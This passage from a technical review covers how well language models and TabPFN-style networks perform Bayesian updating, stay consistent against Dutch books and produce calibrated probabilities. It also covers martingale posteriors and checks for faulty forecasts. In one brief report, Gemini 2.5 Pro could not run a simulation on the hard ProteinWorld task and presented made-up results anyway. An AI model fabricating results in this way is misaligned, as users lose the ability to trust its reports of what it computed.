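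When allowed to reason, the same Gemma model wrote out the normal density for each protein, multiplied it by the prior and rescaled the results to get posterior probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. With reasoning, the three newer models' posteriors were almost exact across the simple version of ProteinWorld, however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B identified the proteins as accurately as exact Bayesian inference. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or truncated answers. The models also tended to recheck a correct result for thousands of tokens, which would take a lot of compute in a long series of updates.

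On 20 Questions, reasoning greatly reduced the divergence, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Part of this improvement may come from a change in how the researchers measured the probabilities. Without reasoning, they read the probabilities from the model's "Yes" and "No" tokens, whereas with reasoning they asked the model to state them as numbers. In ProteinWorld the models stated numbers in both conditions, so that comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning.

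Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model tested on the full hard version. It correctly identified that the integral had no formula and that random simulation was the right approach. It could not run a simulation but reported made-up results anyway. The next table shows one case with four proteins, including a variant in which the prompt told the model not to simulate.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
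|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| KL divergence (bits) | – | 1.55 | 7.1 | 0.001 |

A uniform guess of 0.25 for each protein would have had a divergence of only 0.06 bits, so the model would have done far better here by ignoring the evidence. The divergence is infinite when a model assigns zero probability to a possible outcome, so Filbry and colleagues replace zeros with one in a million, and the figure of 7.1 bits depends on that choice. The zeros are still a serious error, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

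When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million draws per protein. Over the 40 hard runs, its average divergence fell close to zero and it matched the reference Bayesian at identifying proteins. This is strong evidence that the model can set up and solve such a problem, but not that the network's own forecasts approximate the posterior, since the Python program did the integration.

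These results also don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues. ProteinWorld's prompt supplies the correct prior and every likelihood, so the model only has to do the calculation. In most real problems, the hard part is judging how much each piece of evidence should count. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models overreacted to new data on every dataset, apparently overwriting most of the prior at the first update. In games with hidden information, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that beliefs decoded from inside a model were initially closer to Bayesian updating than the beliefs it stated, and that updating became less Bayesian over long interactions.

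The models in these comparisons are mostly small or old. The newest in Filbry and colleagues' study, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, have 26 to 35 billion parameters. The study did not test GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which the researchers used to help edit the paper and tidy its code. The simple version of ProteinWorld leaves more capable models little room to improve, so tests that require a model to supply the likelihood itself would reveal more about them.

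### Dutch books within and across conversations

A posterior must be a probability distribution. Filbry and colleagues checked whether models' forecasts meet this requirement by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. A forecaster who gives an event probability q is assumed to buy or sell, at price q, a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a candidate who is not a Democrat 55%. A forecaster with these probabilities would pay 1.05 for two contracts that together always pay 1.

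Gemini also gave a 60% probability to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbas region by a certain date, and 80% to it controlling at least 75%. Suppose a forecaster used these probabilities as prices for contracts that pay 1 if the event happens. Someone could buy the first contract from the forecaster for 0.60 and sell it the second for 0.80. If Russia controls at least 75%, both contracts pay out and the payouts cancel. If it controls less than 70%, neither pays out. In between, only the first does, and the forecaster has to pay it. The forecaster therefore loses at least 0.20 in every case.

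The researchers built 30 such scenarios from forecasting questions. Ten tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, ten tested whether a stricter condition ever gets a higher probability, and ten tested whether two wordings of the same question get the same answer. When they asked each question in a new conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B failed more than half the scenarios in almost every category. When they asked related questions in one conversation, failures fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

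The failure rates across conversations are hard to interpret. Any difference, however small, counted as a failure, and the researchers sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model might fail even if asked the same question twice. A few of the pairs are also not equivalent. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, and Elon Musk could leave Tesla's top job without being removed from it.

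The good results within a conversation also have a simple explanation, since a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100% to give a consistent probability for the opposite outcome. Consistency within a conversation is enough when a model states a whole posterior at once, as in ProteinWorld. But a user who asks related questions on different days may get probabilities that don't fit together, unless the earlier answers are in the prompt. Passing these tests also doesn't show that a model updates correctly, because the tests compare probabilities based on the same evidence.

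## When a stated probability can be trusted

Probabilities that fit together can still be wrong. Someone who acts on forecasts of 70% needs such events to happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster with this property is calibrated, which in symbols means that

$$P(Y = 1 \mid q) = q$$

for every forecast q, where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Calibration is not the same as being Bayesian, and neither guarantees the other.

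### Calibrated on average, not for every coin

Suppose coins have uniformly distributed biases, and one of them lands tails three times in a row. The exact posterior predictive distribution (PPD) gives a 20% probability of heads on the next flip. Among coins from this prior that start with three tails, 20% land heads next, so the forecast is calibrated. Every exact PPD is calibrated on data from its own prior, because the probability it gives an event is by definition how often that event follows the same history.

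But this share is an average over coins with different biases. If every coin in actual use is fair, one in eight still starts with three tails, and half of those show heads next. The forecast of 0.2 is then 30 percentage points too low, although the network's inference was correct.

Calibration is also easy to achieve without learning anything. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, shows what is missing. Lower is better, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that always saying 50% scores 0.25. In 1973 Murphy split the score into three parts, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to evaluate AI forecasters:

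$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(q-f_q)^2\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_q-f)^2\big]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $f_q$ is how often the event happens when the forecast is q, and f is the base rate, how often it happens overall. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. For forecasts made after three flips, the parts are:

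| Forecast | Coins | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPD, uniform prior | Uniform biases | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Always 0.5 | Uniform biases | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| PPD, uniform prior | All fair | 0.03 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Always 0.5 | All fair | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A forecast that always equals the base rate is perfectly calibrated in both populations, but it has no resolution. A doctor who tells every patient that they have a 1% chance of a disease is calibrated if 1% of them have it, but that number doesn't show which patients are more likely to be sick.

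Most studies report the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%, and find the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin (*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, 2026). The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts per bin. It is 0.15 for the posterior predictive distribution (PPD) on fair coins and zero for a constant forecast of 0.5, so readers should always consider it alongside a score that rewards resolution.

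A small amortization error limits miscalibration on data from the training prior, but not necessarily on other data. For yes-or-no outcomes from that prior, Pinsker's inequality implies that a network with an amortization error of 0.02 bits has an ECE of at most 0.083.

### Chance and ignorance in one number

The PPD under a uniform prior is 0.2 after three tails, and it is also 0.2 after 59 heads in 298 flips. In both cases the next flip has a variance of 0.16, but aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance of the bias) contribute different shares:

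$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{0.16} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

After three flips, uncertainty about the bias θ contributes 0.027 to the variance of the next flip, and the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.16. After 298 flips, it contributes 0.0005, and the standard deviation is 0.02. A reader cannot tell from a single probability which case applies.

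Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* that existing programs use TabPFN's total variance to choose experiments. These programs repeatedly select experiments whose outcomes are merely noisy, although further trials of them yield little information.

### Martingale posteriors

If we could see all future flips of a coin, we would know its bias, so uncertainty about the bias is uncertainty about the flips we haven't seen. Martingale posteriors, which Fong, Holmes and Walker introduced in 2023, use this idea to derive a posterior from forecasts alone. As in predictive Monte Carlo, a program extends the data many times with draws from the forecasts and computes the quantity of interest from each extended dataset. The distribution of the results is the martingale posterior. If the PPD is exact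 and each extension is infinitely long, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Three groups have adapted the idea to prior-fitted networks (PFNs), whose forecasts don't have the exact martingale property.

Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, call the PFN only once, for the forecast at a chosen query. A fixed rule supplies the later updates. If $P_{k-1}$ is the current cumulative distribution and $y_k$ the latest draw, the rule is

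$$P_k(y) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{k-1}(y) + \alpha\, H\big(P_{k-1}(y),\,P_{k-1}(y_k)\big)$$

where H is a slightly smoothed step at the new draw. Averaged over the possible draws, the second part equals $P_{k-1}(y)$, so the martingale property holds exactly. The weight α shrinks at a rate that depends on the number of rows n and columns d, which makes the intervals narrow roughly as $n^{-2/(1.1d+4)}$. With ten columns, ten times as many rows narrow them by about a quarter.

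This method is fast, but its measure of ignorance comes from an assumed learning rate, not from the network. The procedure uses only the starting forecast, n and d, so two queries with the same forecast get the same interval, even if one lies among hundreds of similar rows and the other has none nearby.

*TabMGP* uses TabPFN to simulate new rows of a table. For each row, the program draws the inputs at random from rows already in the table, and TabPFN supplies the outcome. After adding 500 or more rows, the program fits an ordinary linear or logistic regression to the whole table. The result is a posterior for the regression's coefficients, which are often what a scientist wants to know. The method assumes that the coefficients converge as simulated rows accumulate. No one has proved that they do with TabPFN, so users have to check that the coefficients' average distance from the starting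 estimate levels off.

Fortini and colleagues avoid simulation altogether. They feed the real rows to TabPFN one at a time and record the change $\Delta_k$ that row k makes to the forecast. The estimated variance due to ignorance is

$$\frac{\Delta_1^2 + 4\Delta_2^2 + 9\Delta_3^2 + \dots + n^2\Delta_n^2}{n^2}$$

The coin example shows why this works. Under the uniform prior, flip k changes the forecast by the previous forecast's error divided by k + 2. Multiplying by k roughly undoes the division, so the terms in the numerator average about θ(1 − θ). The fraction is then close to θ(1 − θ)/n, which is the correct posterior variance when n is large. The approximation is poor when n is small. After three tails, it gives a standard deviation of 0.09, but the correct value is 0.16.

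The proof requires any systematic drift in the forecasts to be small or to cancel out. The researchers found that a small network trained on coin flips was consistent with this, but they did not test TabPFN because simulation noise would have obscured the result. They also had to assume how fast TabPFN's updates shrink.

All three groups measured coverage, which is how often an interval or region contains the true value:

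| Method | Test | Target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN once, then fixed rule | 90% quantiles, 8 real datasets | 90% | 72–99% with TabPFN or TabICL |
| Bootstrap with TabPFN | Same | 90% | 57–90% |
| TabPFN for every simulated row | Linear regression, 7 synthetic setups | 95% | 99–100% |
| Same | Linear regression, 9 real datasets | 95% | 90–100% |
| Same | Logistic regression, 4 synthetic setups | 95% | 78–91% |
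| Same | Logistic regression, 10 real datasets | 95% | 87–100% |
| Size of past updates | Whole curve, 3 simulated sources, 200 rows | 95% | 48–88% |
| Same | Same, 1,000 rows | 95% | 96–100% |

The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which redraws the rows at random and repeats the prediction. It does clearly worse than the fixed rule on the same datasets. But when Fortini and colleagues tried the fixed rule on count data with 1,000 rows, its intervals at single points contained the truth only 7% of the time. The proof that the rule converges assumes a continuous outcome, so it doesn't cover counts.

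Nobody knows the true quantiles of the eight real datasets, so Nagler and Rügamer used in their place the forecast of a PFN that received the other 80% of the rows. Their test therefore shows whether an interval contains what a PFN would predict with more data. If both forecasts are wrong in the same way, coverage still looks good.

Exact Bayesian inference also does not guarantee coverage for one fixed truth. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.99, three flips nearly always give three heads. Under a uniform prior, the exact posterior's central 90% interval is then 0.47 to 0.987. This interval misses the true value, as do the intervals for every other result of three flips, so coverage is zero for this coin. Coverage is 100% for a fair coin and exactly 90% when averaged over all coins from the prior. A shortfall in the table could therefore come from a poor approximation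 or from a prior that gives the tested case little weight.

### When the network itself is wrong

A faulty network might output 0.2 as the probability of heads regardless of the flips it receives. Its forecast never changes, so every $\Delta_k$ is zero, and the method of Fortini and colleagues would give a bias of 0.2 with no uncertainty. Simulating with the same network would give nearly the same result, because long runs of flips sampled from its forecasts contain about 20% heads.

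Hülskamp and colleagues write that such methods measure the uncertainty that remains for a fixed network and do not capture amortization error. In Nagler and Rügamer's experiments, coverage depended on TabPFN's starting forecast. It fell when they narrowed the forecast to 80% of its width and rose when they widened it by 25%. They also prove that a difference between two starting forecasts carries over almost fully into the resulting posteriors.

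TabPFN shows a milder version of this fault. In two classification tests, it gives all classes equal probability far from the data, and Fortini and colleagues' method attributes nearly all of this uncertainty to chance, although the lack of nearby data would be the natural explanation. The researchers suggest that such low estimates of uncertainty from lack of data could help keep an automated search close to familiar, safe candidates, but they mislead a user who wants to know whether the network has enough evidence.

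Even without faults, the answer depends on what the simulation assumes about future data. *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (2024) compares several assumptions on one small example. If the simulation assumes that future data resemble past data, uncertainty is small and lies mostly along the boundary between classes. If it assumes that future points can appear anywhere with any label, uncertainty is large except where evidence is plentiful. According to the paper, no single martingale posterior is correct unless the true source of the data is known.

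### Calibration on real tables

McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested TabPFN-2.5 on 11 two-class datasets. When the context contained equal numbers of both classes, its probabilities were well calibrated. As one class became rarer, its probabilities increasingly favoured the majority class.

This sounds like a defect of the network, but much of it would appear with an exact PPD. The test rows were always half and half, whatever the context. Suppose 10% of the context rows belong to the minority class, and a particular kind of row has a 10% chance of belonging to it. In a balanced test set, minority rows are nine times as common relative to majority rows, so the odds of 1 to 9 become even. A forecast of 10% that was right for the context is 40 points too low for the test. The general correction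 for a balanced target is

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where π is the minority share in the context. The corrected forecast q′ passes 50% exactly when q passes π. McDowell and colleagues' most accurate remedy was to predict the minority class whenever its probability exceeds π instead of 50%. Averaged over all datasets and settings, this raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) from 71% to 79%, and accuracy on the worse-predicted class from 45% to 73%. That this threshold works so well suggests that TabPFN's probabilities were roughly right for the mix of classes in its context.

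Lee's *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment* likewise describes the lean as most harmful when class frequencies differ between context and test, and corrects the probabilities without retraining. Either remedy would make the probabilities less accurate if the new cases were as imbalanced as the context, as when a lender's future borrowers default as rarely as past ones. These networks can also perform well when some classes are rare. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results of 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, and their lead was largest in small and strongly imbalanced samples.

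*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 on data further from its training prior. Existing networks converted images, texts and sounds into lists of numbers, from which TabPFN-2.5 and eight standard classifiers predicted the labels. Over 22,820 comparisons, TabPFN had the best average rank on both log loss and ECE, while logistic regression was very slightly ahead on accuracy. In a typical setting with 100 examples per class, TabPFN's ECE was between a fifth and a half of the other methods' average.

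The advantage was weaker with only five examples per class, and calibration deteriorated when TabPFN received all the raw dimensions instead of a compressed version. Context and test rows had equal numbers of each class in nearly all comparisons, so the study did not encounter the problem McDowell and colleagues found. It shows that calibration can carry over to unfamiliar kinds of input, but it does not show whether calibration holds when class frequencies change.

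### Three kinds of probability from a language model

A user can get a probability from a language model by reading the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens, asking the model to state a percentage, or asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes up.

Pretraining minimizes log loss on tokens, so in theory token probabilities should be the best calibrated. But they depend on wording, and most users care about meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and compared each group's share of the samples with accuracy. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated in nearly all tests when they answered directly, and this included models with under a billion parameters.

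The base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering, probably because wrong reasoning leads to many different answers. If 60% of the attempts reach the right answer and the rest are split among many wrong ones, the most common answer is almost always right, even though its share is only 60%.

Later training tends to have the opposite effect. As with coin flips, training that rewards correct answers teaches a model to give its best guess every time. If the evidence gives that guess a 60% probability, repeated samples will all give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research on a similar effect called "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences makes a model neglect alternatives that may be correct.

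OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report documented a higher expected calibration error (ECE) after instruction tuning, according to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026). *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, says that reinforcement learning can make calibration even worse.

Stated percentages may offer a way around this problem, but studies disagree about how well they work. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews the conflicting results. One 2023 study found stated confidence better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. Two 2024 studies found token probabilities better on less common questions, and agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The paper itself finds that which of the three works best can change with the method of measurement, even for the same answers, so no general ranking is safe.

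Measurements on recent reasoning models show large calibration errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) samples repeated responses and averages the stated percentages from those that reached the most common answer. Before calibration training, the ECE was 17.6 percentage points on questions like those used in the training and 30.5 on others. Training reduced it to 9.7 and 18.2. Another estimate used the token probabilities of the first digit of the stated confidence. On unfamiliar questions, training improved its Brier score from 0.312 to 0.228. Always assuming a 50% chance of a correct answer would score 0.25, which is better than this estimate did before training.

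A model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable mistakes if its confidence never affects whether it answers, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes.

Forecasting real events is a cleaner test, because the answers cannot be in the training data if the events happen later. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites Brier scores (lower is better) from a 2024 benchmark: 0.096 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records), 0.122 for the best language model with access to a crowd's forecast, and 0.136 without it. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), language models in later studies narrowed the gap to superforecasters but did not close it.

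*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four leading models with the betting market on all 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the market. The four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so a second model would rarely have given a user a different favourite. One tournament also has too few matches to settle small differences. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave its pick a 70% chance in all 104 matches, the share of correct picks would typically differ from 70% by four or five points.

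### What each check can reveal

No single check finds every fault. The following table applies five of them to a network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases:

| Fault | Known answer | Simulated calibration | Separately trained copies | Reordering | Held-out real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.5 | Yes | No | Only if copies differ | No | No |
| Forecasts too close to 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes | Only if copies differ | No | Yes |
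| Recent flips count more | Yes | Sometimes | Only if copies differ | Yes | Sometimes |
| Matches the PPD, but real coins are all fair | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A known-answer test compares the network's prediction for each input with an exact PPD or a long MCMC run. It is the most direct test of inference and the only one in the table that detects the network that ignores its data. It works only when the prior is simple enough to let us compute or accurately approximate the PPD, so a PFN or language model that passes may still fail on the complicated problems people use it for. It also cannot show that the prior suits the real world.

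Simulation-based calibration needs only a program that can draw from the prior. The program draws a hidden parameter and generates data from it. The network then produces, say, 99 posterior samples from the data, and the test records where the true parameter ranks among them. Over many repetitions, all 100 possible ranks should be equally common. If the true parameter ranks near the top or bottom too often, the posteriors are too narrow. A network that always returns the prior also passes, just as always stating the base rate is calibrated. Because the test averages over the prior, it can miss failures on rare inputs. Developers can run it on PFNs as often as they like, but not on language models, because nobody can draw from the prior behind their training text.

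Comparing forecasts from independently trained networks requires neither labels nor a known posterior, so it can flag individual forecasts on real data. It misses any error that the networks share. Disagreement on real data also reflects how far the data are from the training prior, so strong disagreement does not identify its cause. Few users can train several large language models, and models from different companies may still share much of their training text.

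Reordering the examples is another test that takes little compute and needs no labels. If a language model's forecast moves by 20 points when the same independent examples arrive in a different order, at least one of the two forecasts is 10 or more points away from any answer that doesn't depend on order. The test is useless for TabPFN, which ignores row order by design.

Of the checks in the table, only labelled cases from actual use can expose a wrong prior. They can also be used to recalibrate the forecasts through temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of every forecast by one number, chosen to minimize log loss on held-out cases. Dividing by 2, for instance, turns 90% into 75%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, scaling brought the other classifiers' ECE down to the level of unscaled TabPFN. TabPFN still had lower log loss and higher accuracy than any of them, and scaling improved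 its calibration too.

Rescaling a model's probabilities to match held-out cases corrects them only on average. Suppose a model says 70% for two equally large groups of patients whose true rates are 50% and 90%. It looks perfectly calibrated overall, so rescaling changes nothing. Checking each group separately would reveal the error, but only with enough cases in each. It takes about 100 outcomes to tell a true rate of 60% from a stated 70%, and about 800 to tell a true rate of 2% from a stated 1%. The correction also holds only as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones. For a one-off question, such as who will win a particular election, the closest substitute is the model's record on similar questions, and someone has to judge which questions are similar.
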